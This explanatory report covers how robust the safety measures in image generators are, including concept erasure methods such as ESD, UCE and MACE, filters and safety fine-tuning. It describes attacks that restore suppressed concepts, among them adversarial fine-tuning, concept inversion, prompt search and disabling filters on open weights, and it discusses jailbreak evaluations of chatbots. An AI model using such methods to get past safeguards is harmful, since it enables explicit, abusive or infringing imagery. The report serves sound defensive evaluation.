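# Testing whether safety measures in image generators survive fine-tuning and concept attacks

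## How image generators work, how they are made safer and who attacks them

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some of these models, such as OpenAI's DALL·E 3, are hosted services that people can use only through a website or a programming interface. Others, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev, are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with a suitable computer can run or alter a copy. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model draws.

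Developers train image generators on very large collections of captioned images from the web. The collections include pornography, violent scenes, copyrighted art and photographs of real people, and the models can imitate all of it. Developers therefore add safety measures meant to keep certain concepts out of the pictures. A concept is anything an image can depict that a safety measure targets, such as nudity, a painter's style or a named person. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a concept as a property plus a function that classifies every image as showing the property or not. This function is often hard to write because people disagree about what counts as sexually explicit or as a recognisable likeness.

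Researchers and developers test whether such measures still work when someone tries to defeat them or retrains the model for another purpose. In this report, "original model" means the generator before a safety measure is added, and "protected model" means the generator with the measure in place, before any attack.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most published tests use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. The design behind Stable Diffusion comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It has three parts (a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder), and generation runs like this:

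1. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors form the text embedding.
2. The program fills a small grid with random numbers. The grid is the latent, a compressed stand-in for the picture, and at this point it is pure noise.
3. The denoising network, which in Stable Diffusion is of a type called a U-Net, takes in the latent, the text embedding and the number of the current step, and predicts the noise in the latent. The program removes some of that noise and runs the network again, many times over.
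4. The decoder half of the autoencoder expands the cleaned latent into a full-size image in a single pass.

Working on a latent takes much less computing than working on pixels, because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail too fine for anyone to notice. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor (GPU).

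Training runs the process the other way. The program compresses a real image into a latent $z$, adds a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error of the network's guess, given the caption $c$ and the step $t$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$$

The prompt influences the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers, and several safety measures work on these layers. Each layer has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which multiply each token's vector to give a "key" and a "value". The layer compares the keys with "queries" computed from each region of the half-finished image. Where a query and a key match well, the layer adds more of that token's value to the region. If the prompt contains "dog", this process determines which part of the image becomes a dog and what the dog looks like.

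One more piece of machinery matters for safety. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, simply by deleting the condition at random during training. At generation time the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference. Call the prediction with the prompt $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ and the prediction without it $\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$. With a guidance scale $\alpha$ greater than 1, the program uses

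$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

The bracket is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the image harder towards the prompt but makes the results somewhat less varied. A minus sign in front of the bracket pushes the image away from the prompt, and a family of safety methods is based on this.

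Flow-matching models such as FLUX also start from noise in a latent space, but their network predicts a velocity, the direction and rate at which the latent should move towards a clean image, as *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) and *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) describe. FLUX also replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, so researchers have to adapt U-Net methods before using them on FLUX.

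### Retraining a finished model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data so that it gets better at producing similar images. A games studio might fine-tune a generator on its own drawings. Developers also fine-tune models to suppress a concept, and attackers fine-tune them again to bring it back.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the adapted version of a weight matrix $W$ as $W + BD$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $D$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a shared inner dimension of ten, $B$ and $D$ together have only 20,000 numbers to train. LoRA works with so few because the change that a new task requires usually has a simple structure,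 even when $W$ itself does not.

Personalisation is fine-tuning on a handful of pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog or person, so that the model can place that subject in new scenes. According to Creţu and colleagues, personalisation and LoRA fine-tuning both typically take less than an hour on a small GPU.

### Four kinds of safety measure

Developers can make a generator safer before training by filtering the data. GLIDE, an early OpenAI generator, was trained on a dataset without any pictures of people. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images from the training data and trained again, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. Removing abuse images alone may not be enough, because a generator can combine things it has only seen separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and separate adult sexual content might produce abuse imagery even if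 the data contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Filtering also affects only part of the generator, since developers usually train just the U-Net from scratch and reuse the text encoder and autoencoder from earlier projects. Even in the part that is trained, the effect of filtering is hard to predict, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced explicit images.

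Concept erasure alters a trained model's weights so that the model no longer depicts a chosen concept. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a new model. According to Lu and colleagues, a good erasure should remove the concept whether a prompt names it or uses a synonym, and should leave unrelated concepts unchanged. These aims conflict, because an erasure broad enough to catch every synonym tends to remove neighbouring concepts too.

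Safety fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it uses examples or judgements of acceptable output to guide the changes. The distinction between safety fine-tuning and erasure is loose, and some papers don't make it. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats both as "parameter fine-tuning" and sorts the methods by the data they need. In that study, "NSFW" (not safe for work) covers nudity, violence and horror. Some methods need only the name of the concept, while others train on safe pictures that stand in for the unwanted ones. SalUn uses unsafe pictures to find the weights that respond most to the concept, then retrains the model to associate the concept with safe pictures. Fine-tuning can also use people's ratings, as in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*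 (2024), or a numerical reward that training aims to maximise, as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026) for flow-matching models.

Filters leave the model's weights unchanged. An input filter screens the prompt, for example against a list of banned words, and an output filter runs an image classifier on the finished picture. The first Stable Diffusion release came with an output filter that replaced explicit images with a black square, and OpenAI trained separate classifiers for several kinds of unsafe content in DALL·E 3. An input filter that checks only for offensive wording will miss many unsafe images, because inoffensive prompts can also produce them. Chen and colleagues measured this by generating images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and having three annotators label each one. About 99% of the prompts from Lexica, a collection of image prompts, scored below 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, yet 54%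 of the resulting images were unsafe. Prompts from the forum 4chan all scored above 0.8, but only 23% of their images were unsafe.

Steering at generation time is a middle option between filters and weight changes. Safe Latent Diffusion, for instance, uses guidance with the sign reversed to push each image away from unsafe content as it forms. Like a filter, it offers no protection if someone runs the model without it.

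### Concept erasure in detail: ESD, UCE and MACE

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, builds that reversed guidance into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needed no images for this, only the name of the concept. In a later version of the paper Gandikota and colleagues state the goal as a probability. If $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the chance that the original model produces image $x$, the protected model should follow

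$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the original model's probability that the concept $c$ describes the image $x$. The more clearly an image shows the concept, the larger the denominator and the less often the image is generated. The strength $\eta$ sets how steep the penalty is.

Nobody can train on that formula directly, so the method translates it into noise predictions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, $\theta$. The second copy produces a partly denoised image $x_t$ from a prompt that names the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the concept ($\epsilon^*_{\text{concept}}$) and once without it ($\epsilon^*_{\text{blank}}$). Training moves the second copy's own prediction for the concept towards this target:

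$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_{\text{concept}} - \epsilon^*_{\text{blank}})$$

This is the guidance formula with a minus sign. When $\eta = 1$, the target is twice the prediction without the concept minus the prediction with it, so naming the concept shifts the prediction by the same amount as before but in the opposite direction. ESD needs no collection of unwanted pictures because it computes the target from what the original model has already learned about the concept.

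The ESD variants differ in which weights they train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. With Van Gogh as the target, it removed his style when the prompt named him and barely changed other painters' styles. ESD-u trains everything in the U-Net except cross-attention. It also stripped traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles, which is a fault when the target is one painter but an advantage when it is nudity, because nudity often appears in response to prompts that never mention it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-u for nudity. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* disputes the need for ESD-u and speculates that the problem is the negative-guidance target itself, since other methods built on negative guidance also struggled to reduce nudity. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the target used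 beyond the U-Net, which applies the same negative guidance to the velocity predictions of flow-matching models.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, reaches the weights by a different route. ESD makes many small adjustments, whereas Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute the new weights in one go. The edit covers only the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. The developer draws up a list $E$ of concepts to edit and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, and chooses for each edited concept $c_i$ a new output $v_i^*$. To erase an artist, $v_i^*$ is the output that the old matrix gave for a bland word such as "art". To tone down nudity, it is the output for an empty prompt. The new matrix $W$ should then make this sum as small as possible:

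$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

The left-hand sum redirects the edited concepts, and the right-hand sum holds the preserved ones in place. This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a straight line through points, and it has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

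"Closed-form" means that a formula gives the edited weights directly, without a training loop. The edit takes under a minute. In effect, it changes which concept a word is linked to, and it leaves every weight outside those matrices unchanged.

UCE can edit many concepts at once, up to a limit. In the experiments on artists, the image-and-text model CLIP scored how well ordinary images matched their prompts. The score was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 after UCE erased 100 artists and 21.1 after it erased 500. Image quality had also collapsed by 500.

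MACE, short for mass concept erasure, extends this line of work. Lu and colleagues found that information about a concept spreads to the words around it, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. Their method starts with a closed-form edit of the surrounding words, so that they behave as though the prompt had named something more general. It then trains a separate LoRA for each concept, which suppresses attention to the concept's name in the parts of the image where the concept would appear. A second closed-form step merges the LoRAs into one set of weights. Most of the LoRA training targets the later denoising steps, because early on a portrait is only a vague outline that could become anyone, and changing those steps to remove one person named Paul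 would also damage images of other people named Paul.

Lu and colleagues erased 100 concepts this way and reported better results than earlier methods on objects, celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE as computationally demanding, because every concept needs its own LoRA, and as unusable on autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece without denoising steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a later closed-form method, EMCID, that makes more than 1,000 edits at once.

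### Why tests of open models concentrate on the weights

A filter is a separate program that runs before or after the generator. On a hosted service, users cannot access the model without going through the filter. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, however, controls the software around it and can run the generator without a filter. Gandikota and colleagues made this point about Stable Diffusion's own filter in 2023. Lu and colleagues extend it to steering at generation time, which they consider effective only when people use the model through an interface that the provider controls.

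Testers of an open model set its filter aside, because a determined attacker can switch it off, and examine how data filtering, erasure or safety fine-tuning changed the weights. For a hosted service, the filters belong in the test because attackers face them too, and leaving them out would understate the protection.

The claim that erasure survives publication of a model's weights has not held up. Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that nobody could circumvent ESD even with access to the weights, and concluded that developers could safely distribute an erased model. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that fine-tuning brings erased concepts back.

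### Who attacks, and with what

A concept attack is an attempt to make a protected model depict a suppressed concept. The attacked model is the protected model as the attacker uses it, with chosen inputs or altered weights. Creţu and colleagues describe an attacker by what they can choose: how to change the model, which prompts to send, and which random noise to start from.

A user of a hosted service normally controls only the prompt. With this black-box access, the user sends inputs and sees outputs, while the provider keeps the weights and usually picks the noise. An attacker therefore looks for wording that gets past both the filters and any safety changes the provider made to the model. Some providers also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, which lets customers change weights they never see.

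A person with the weights has white-box access. They can do all of this, and can also choose the starting noise, calculate how each small change to an input would alter the image, and retrain the model on pictures of the suppressed concept, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. Such work once took technical skill, but Creţu and colleagues report that tutorials and one-click web services have since removed much of that barrier.

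Attackers also have different aims, and a safety measure may block one but not another. An attacker may accept any image that shows the concept, or may want a photorealistic one or the likeness of a particular person. Each extra requirement lowers the share of images that satisfy the attacker, who will typically have to generate more of them to get a suitable one.

No tester can try every prompt and every way of retraining, so Creţu and colleagues measure security by the attacker's time. Let $t_1$ be the time to alter the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one image, and $Q_\alpha$ the number of images the attacker needs for a chance $\alpha$ of at least one success (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the guidance scale). The model is secure against that attacker if

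$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_{\max}$ is a period the developer considers long enough, for example 20 years. If each image succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is $1-(1-r)^n$. A success rate of one in ten sounds low, but it gives the attacker a 95% chance within 29 images, and a GPU produces each of them in seconds. A hosted service therefore has to make $Q_\alpha$ very large. For an open-weight model the number that matters is $t_1$, and the standard that Creţu and colleagues propose is severe: restoring the concept should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

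In the remaining case, a user weakens the safety measure by accident. They download a protected model and fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, such as drawing in a house style or generating pictures of their pet. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, including those that carry the safety measure. Aladawi and colleagues describe erased concepts returning after training on unrelated pictures, an effect known as concept resurgence. The user has no reason to look for the erased concept and may share the model without knowing that its protection has weakened.

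## Which models to compare and what to measure

Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts whose image shows the suppressed concept, according to a human or software judge. Readers can interpret an ASR only if they also know how often the original model produced the concept and how much the safety measure had reduced that rate before the attack.

Early results on ESD show that an ASR can mislead unless it is compared with how often the original model draws the same object. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used ESD to erase everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then attacked with Concept Inversion, which leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a new word vector that brings the object back. After the attack, an image classifier found a cassette player in 6.2%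 of 500 images and a golf ball in 28.6%. In the original model's images, it had found a cassette player in 6.4% and a golf ball in 96.2%. So although the ASR was higher for golf balls, the attack had restored less than a third of the model's ability to draw them, compared with nearly all of its ability to draw cassette players.

### How much of the loss comes back

The minimum is three scores for the same concept: the original model's, the protected model's without an attack, and the protected model's under attack. Take an invented example. The original model shows the concept in 60% of images, the protected model in 5% and the attacked model in 45%. The safety measure removed 55 percentage points and the attack brought back 40 of them, or 73%. With $o$, $p$ and $a$ for the three scores, the share of the loss that returns is

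$$R = \frac{a - p}{o - p}$$

Applied to the ESD results of Pham and colleagues, the formula gives very different answers for different objects:

| Object | Original model | ESD, no attack | ESD, attacked | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.2% | 97% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 93% |
| Church | 79.6% | 0.8% | 87.4% | 110% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 0.2% | 48.2% | 51% |
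| Golf ball | 96.2% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 30% |

Across all ten objects in the experiment the averages give 77%, which describes neither the golf ball nor the church.

The protected model's score without an attack matters because the erasure may already have failed. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests ESD on ten categories of animals and vehicles. After erasure, ordinary prompts still produced the erased category in 26.5% of images on average, compared with 96.1% for the original model. Adversarial prompts raised the average to 66.7%. For automobiles, the rate was 59.3% with ordinary prompts and 95.6% with adversarial ones, so most of the attack's score was present before the attack.

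After Aladawi and colleagues used UCE to erase golf balls, 80% of images still showed one before any attack. In tests by Pham and colleagues, UCE had cut the rate to 0.2%. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings and the format of the text embeddings in their own run caused the failure. Anyone who copied the unattacked score from an earlier paper, instead of measuring it on the model under attack, could mistake a failed erasure like this for a successful attack.

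Even with all three scores, it can be hard to tell which of two protected models is more robust. Suppose one goes from 5% to 45% under attack and a second from 25% to 50%. The second rises less but ends higher, and it had less protection to lose. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), a study of language models, deals with this by saving copies throughout the removal of knowledge, attacking every copy, and comparing copies from two methods that had nearly the same score before the attack. Testers of image generators could do the same, since the strength of an erasure is usually adjustable.

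### Running the same attack on other models

The church in the table scored higher after the attack than it did in the original model, probably because Concept Inversion learns its word vector from photographs of the object, and such a vector can work better than the object's plain name. The same pattern appears with Safe Latent Diffusion, where the ten objects averaged 77.9% in the original model with plain prompts and 79.5% in the attacked one. Part of an attacked model's score can therefore come from a better prompt rather than a weakness in the safety measure. Running the same attack on the original model separates the two, because it shows what the attack scores without the safety measure.

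Tests of fine-tuning need this control too. If a tester retrains the protected model and the original model on the same pictures of a concept for the same time, the remaining gap between them is the protection that survived. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for language models, where the safety measure is training to refuse harmful requests. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores over a set of malicious attacks. The undefended chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.85, and so did a copy with a defence called CRL, which shows that CRL made no difference to these attacks. A reader who saw only the copy's score might have thought the attacks had worn down a useful defence.

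Another control is the protected model after harmless fine-tuning with the same number of images and training steps, but no pictures of the concept. Any retraining changes the weights, which alone can cause concept resurgence. If harmless fine-tuning took the protected model in the invented example to 40%, the pictures of the concept would account for only 5 of the attacked model's 45 points. For the undefended Llama model, Hossain and colleagues measured an average of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, so most of the rise to 0.85 required malicious methods. CRL lowered the harmless figure to 0.26, so it gave some protection against accidents, which a test with only malicious attacks would have missed.

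### A model that never learned the concept

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on pictures of the suppressed concept, so it may simply teach the concept again. The attacked model's score alone therefore can't show whether the protected model had kept any knowledge of the concept. Testers also need to compare it with a model that never learned the concept.

Suppose the attack in the invented example was fine-tuning. If a model trained without the concept also reaches 45% after the same fine-tuning, the fine-tuning alone can explain the score, so the score is no evidence that the erasure left knowledge behind. If the model trained without the concept reaches only 10%, something in the protected model accounts for the other 35 points.

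The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, because both cases end with a model that draws the concept 45% of the time. Comparing the protected model with the untaught one helps show whether the erasure removed the concept, but it doesn't make the protected model any safer to publish. Fine-tuning can add a concept to a model that has never seen it, as Creţu and colleagues did with a cartoon character that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training.

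The protected and untaught models can also reach the same final score at different speeds. If the protected model reached 45% in 50 training steps and the untaught model needed 2,000, the protected model would have kept something that saves the attacker time.

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so experimenters often build this baseline on a small scale. *UNO* (2025) compares image models after unlearning, the removal of chosen training data from a finished model, with a "retraining oracle" trained only on the data that was meant to stay. It trains both for 50 steps on 20 examples of the removed data, then measures how much the share of generated images of the removed kind increases. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies the same idea to language models and treats a model trained on filtered data as the "gold standard" for resisting relearning.

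Attacks through the input need this baseline as well. Pham and colleagues trained two small generators on handwritten digits and left one digit out of one generator's training data. Learning a new word vector worked much worse for the missing digit, which supports their view that Concept Inversion finds knowledge already in the model. Null-text inversion, a probe that starts from a picture of the concept and searches for a way to make the model reproduce it, fails the same check. According to *TINA+* (2026), it can produce recognisable pictures of the target even from a randomly initialised model, so its success on an erased model is no evidence that the model retains knowledge of the concept.

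The same doubt applies to a test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of MACE. They masked part of a picture of the erased concept and had seven protected models fill in the gap. A classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, against 78% for the original model. These results may overstate how badly erasure failed, because the classifier also saw the unmasked part of the picture, and a model that never learned the concept might have scored almost as high. The researchers also used CLIP to compare the filled-in area alone with the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5 and the protected models scored between 22.7 and 26.9, which is clearer evidence that erasure had changed something.

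### What a release adds

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights also needs to know what attackers can already do without those weights. If a free model produces the concept in 50% of images after the same effort, a new model that produces it in 45% adds little to what attackers can do, but it would add a great deal if the best free model reached only 10%.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight language models against the same nine attacks, and for every model the most damaging attack scored above 0.74. Another model scoring 0.8 would therefore hardly stand out. But the score mostly measures whether a model complies, and a more capable model can do more harm at the same level of compliance. Similarly, two image generators may show a concept equally often while only one makes it photorealistic, so the comparison has to cover everything the attacker wants from the picture.

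### The security game

Creţu and colleagues define success from the attacker's side with a game borrowed from cryptography. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker adapts the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, or leaves it as it is.
2. The attacker draws a prompt and some starting noise at random from a range chosen beforehand.
3. The model generates an image from them.
4. A judge labels the image, and the attacker wins if the labels match the ones the attacker wanted.

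The labels can include extra requirements such as photorealism. An ASR estimates $r$, the chance of winning a round, which depends on the model, adaptation, prompts and judge.

As before, at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. Setting this to at least 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives the number of queries, or attempts, the attacker needs:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

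For $r = 0.25$ the right-hand side is 10.4, so the attacker needs 11 attempts. For $r = 0.5$ it is 4.3, so the attacker needs 5. If a safety measure lowers the success rate from 50% to 25%, the attacker must therefore generate six more images. In the invented example, the original model needs 4 attempts, the protected model 59 and the attacked model 6. The attack regained 73% of the lost percentage points, but it removed nearly all of the extra attempts that the safety measure had made necessary.

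The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is reasonable when the attacker draws a new prompt each time, but not when they repeat a single prompt. An average success rate of 50% could mean that half the prompts always work and half never do, in which case retrying a failed prompt would not help. An attacker who notices which prompts work will need fewer attempts than the formula gives.

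Creţu and colleagues' time condition, with their example of 20 years, requires a far lower success rate than any of these. If the attacker skips adaptation and each attempt takes ten seconds, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the success rate could be at most about one in 21 million.

No experiment of ordinary size can establish a rate that low. If all $n$ attempts fail, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates that would give at least a 95% chance of one or more successes in $n$ attempts. The same formula gives the number of attempts an attacker needs, so to show that an attacker needs 63 million attempts, the tester would have to make about 63 million and see every one fail.

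Even that would cover only one way of adapting the model and one way of choosing prompts. Creţu and colleagues give two reasons why nobody can extend the result to every attacker. The theory of what image generators can do is too immature for a formal proof, and there are far too many prompts and noise patterns to try, even before considering other ways of adapting the model. A tester can prove that a model is insecure with one successful attack, but can otherwise show only that it resisted the attacks they tried.

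They also caution that although a handful of attempts is enough to reject a safety measure, thousands may not be enough to approve one, because determined attackers can share computing power, spread their attempts over several accounts and wait for days.

### Giving every model an equal test

Two scores are comparable only if the tests behind them were equally hard. Testers should therefore use the same prompts and the same seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise, for every model. They can then compare the models image by image and count the cases where only one model's image shows the concept. This removes the variation caused by some prompts being easier than others. Creţu and colleagues also trained their filtered and unfiltered models with the same algorithm, settings, starting weights, data order and random noise, which left the filtering as the main difference.

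Many published scores come from tests that differ in all these respects. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, report that erasure methods have been tested on different datasets, with different measures and settings, and provide software that tests twelve of them with one procedure. Eleven start from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Safe Latent Diffusion comes with its own safety-tuned version of the model. Tests are easier to match within a single study. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), for example, uses the same 80 prompts per concept for nine erasure methods and five attacks.

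The attacks being compared must also get the same number of tries at each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on a chatbot, one of which succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the other on 31%. The lower-scoring attack got one answer to each request, while the higher-scoring one got 392 and kept the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The two scores therefore measure different things, and the comparison can't show which attack is better.

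Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a chatbot without any attack. They sent it 160 harmful requests unchanged, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random, and got at least one successful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 elaborate attacks on the same chatbot reached 88%, though a slightly different judge scored the answers. An unattacked baseline should therefore get as many tries as the attack.

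This affects some results on image generators. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested a probe that adds extra noise during generation, runs several times and keeps the image closest to the concept. For UCE, the classifier's rate rose from 4.4% with ordinary prompts to 21.9% with the probe. If the researchers kept the best image from the seven noise levels they tried, repetition alone could explain this rise, because seven independent tries at 4.4% have a 27% chance of at least one success. Repetition alone would not explain the result for ESD-u, because seven tries at 1.0% have only about a 7% chance of at least one success, and the rate with the probe was 27.7%.

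### Attack budgets and curves of success against cost

An attack budget limits the attempts, training images, training steps or computing time an attacker may use. Equal budgets don't require identical settings. Settings that work well on the original model may work badly on a protected one, which will then look robust because the attack was poorly tuned. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pair of model and attack to find the best settings, and reported the most harmful result that passed their check on usefulness.

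Scores from static and adaptive attacks aren't directly comparable either, because static attacks are an easier test. A static attack uses the same fixed inputs for every model, whereas an attacker designs or optimises an adaptive attack against the particular protected model. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) tested their method with both kinds in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*.

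Weak attacks have previously made defences look stronger than they were. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of language models by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps.

Testing at a single attack budget can also be misleading. In one test, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version of the same attack, the model's harmfulness score was 0.82 or more with every defence they tested this way, including Booster.

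Evaluators should plot an attack's success against the effort it takes. For fine-tuning, effort can be measured in training steps or images. Aladawi and colleagues report that an ESD-u model generated golf balls again after fine-tuning on 50 images. For prompting, Creţu and colleagues plot the chance of at least one success against the number of attempts. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) goes further and aims to maximise the delay before a model relearns the concept. Plotting curves for the original, protected and untaught models together shows how much extra effort the safety measure demands and whether the protected model retains traces of the concept that an attacker can build on.

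### Utility

Testers also measure utility, which is how well a model still makes the images it is supposed to make, because a model that produced only grey squares would have an ASR of zero. The protected model needs this check because erasure that damages other images too can look like robustness. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness and utility among seven methods. When they searched for a new word vector, the erased concept appeared in 71.2% of images from UCE but only 6.3% from STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts. However, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of UCE's images and only 52.8% of STEREO's.

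Mansi, Kori and colleagues report the ASR alongside several utility measures, including FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and CLIPScore, which estimates how well each image fits its prompt. They also count the training steps that erasure takes, because the developer must pay for that compute.

Testers also need to check how well the model works after the attack. Hossain and colleagues found that when they looked only for the most harmful-seeming answers, some attacks badly damaged the model. For example, Qwen3-8B's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. So they counted only attacks that reduced a model's score by no more than a tenth. The equivalent check for image generators is whether the attacked model still produces clear, varied pictures that follow the prompt. An attacker may accept some damage, so testers have to judge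 how much would still leave the model useful, and they should show how the results change with a different limit.

### Sampling error

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of images. Suppose 10 of 285 attempts succeed, which is 3.5%. Another 285 attempts could easily give 2% or 5%. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. With an observed rate $\hat r$ from $n$ attempts, its ends are

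$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from about 1.9% to 6.3%. At the top of that range an attacker needs about 46 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and at the bottom about 155.

Small tests leave much more uncertainty. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) checks each erased style with 40 images, using five seeds for each of eight objects. Even if none of the 40 showed the style, the Wilson interval would reach 8.8%, and at that rate an attacker would have a 95% chance of producing the style at least once in 33 attempts. If 56 of 80 prompts succeed, the rate is 70% and the interval runs from 59% to 79%, so a difference of a few points between two attacks on one concept may be due to chance.

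The share of the loss that an attack regains is even less certain, because it is calculated from three estimates. The cassette player's 97% is based on 32 images from the original model, one from the protected model and 31 from the attacked model, out of 500 each. The interval for the original model's 6.4% runs from 4.6% to 8.9%, so even if the other two scores were exact, the regained share could be anywhere from about 70% to well over 100%.

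More images help less when they come from few prompts. The nudity test in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* uses 1,000 images, but only ten prompts from a collection of 4,703. Images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ is the number of images per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between their results, the $n$ images carry about as much information as

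$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 images per prompt and a modest correlation of 0.1, which is an assumed value, 1,000 images are worth about 92. The Wilson formula would give far too narrow an interval if the tester entered 1,000. One image from each of 1,000 prompts would take the same computing time to generate and say much more about how the model responds to prompts that nobody has tried.

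## Theories of why a suppressed concept can return

After the concept of a church is erased, a model that no longer draws one on request may still be able to, having lost only the link from the word to the picture. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues call this guidance-based avoidance. In their other account, destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to draw a church whatever the prompt. Both accounts describe what erasure does to a model, while a separate theory, based on a much simpler model, tries to explain why later training on harmless pictures can undo it.

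### Losing the link or losing the picture

Bayes's rule makes the difference exact. For a concept $c$ and an image $x$,

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

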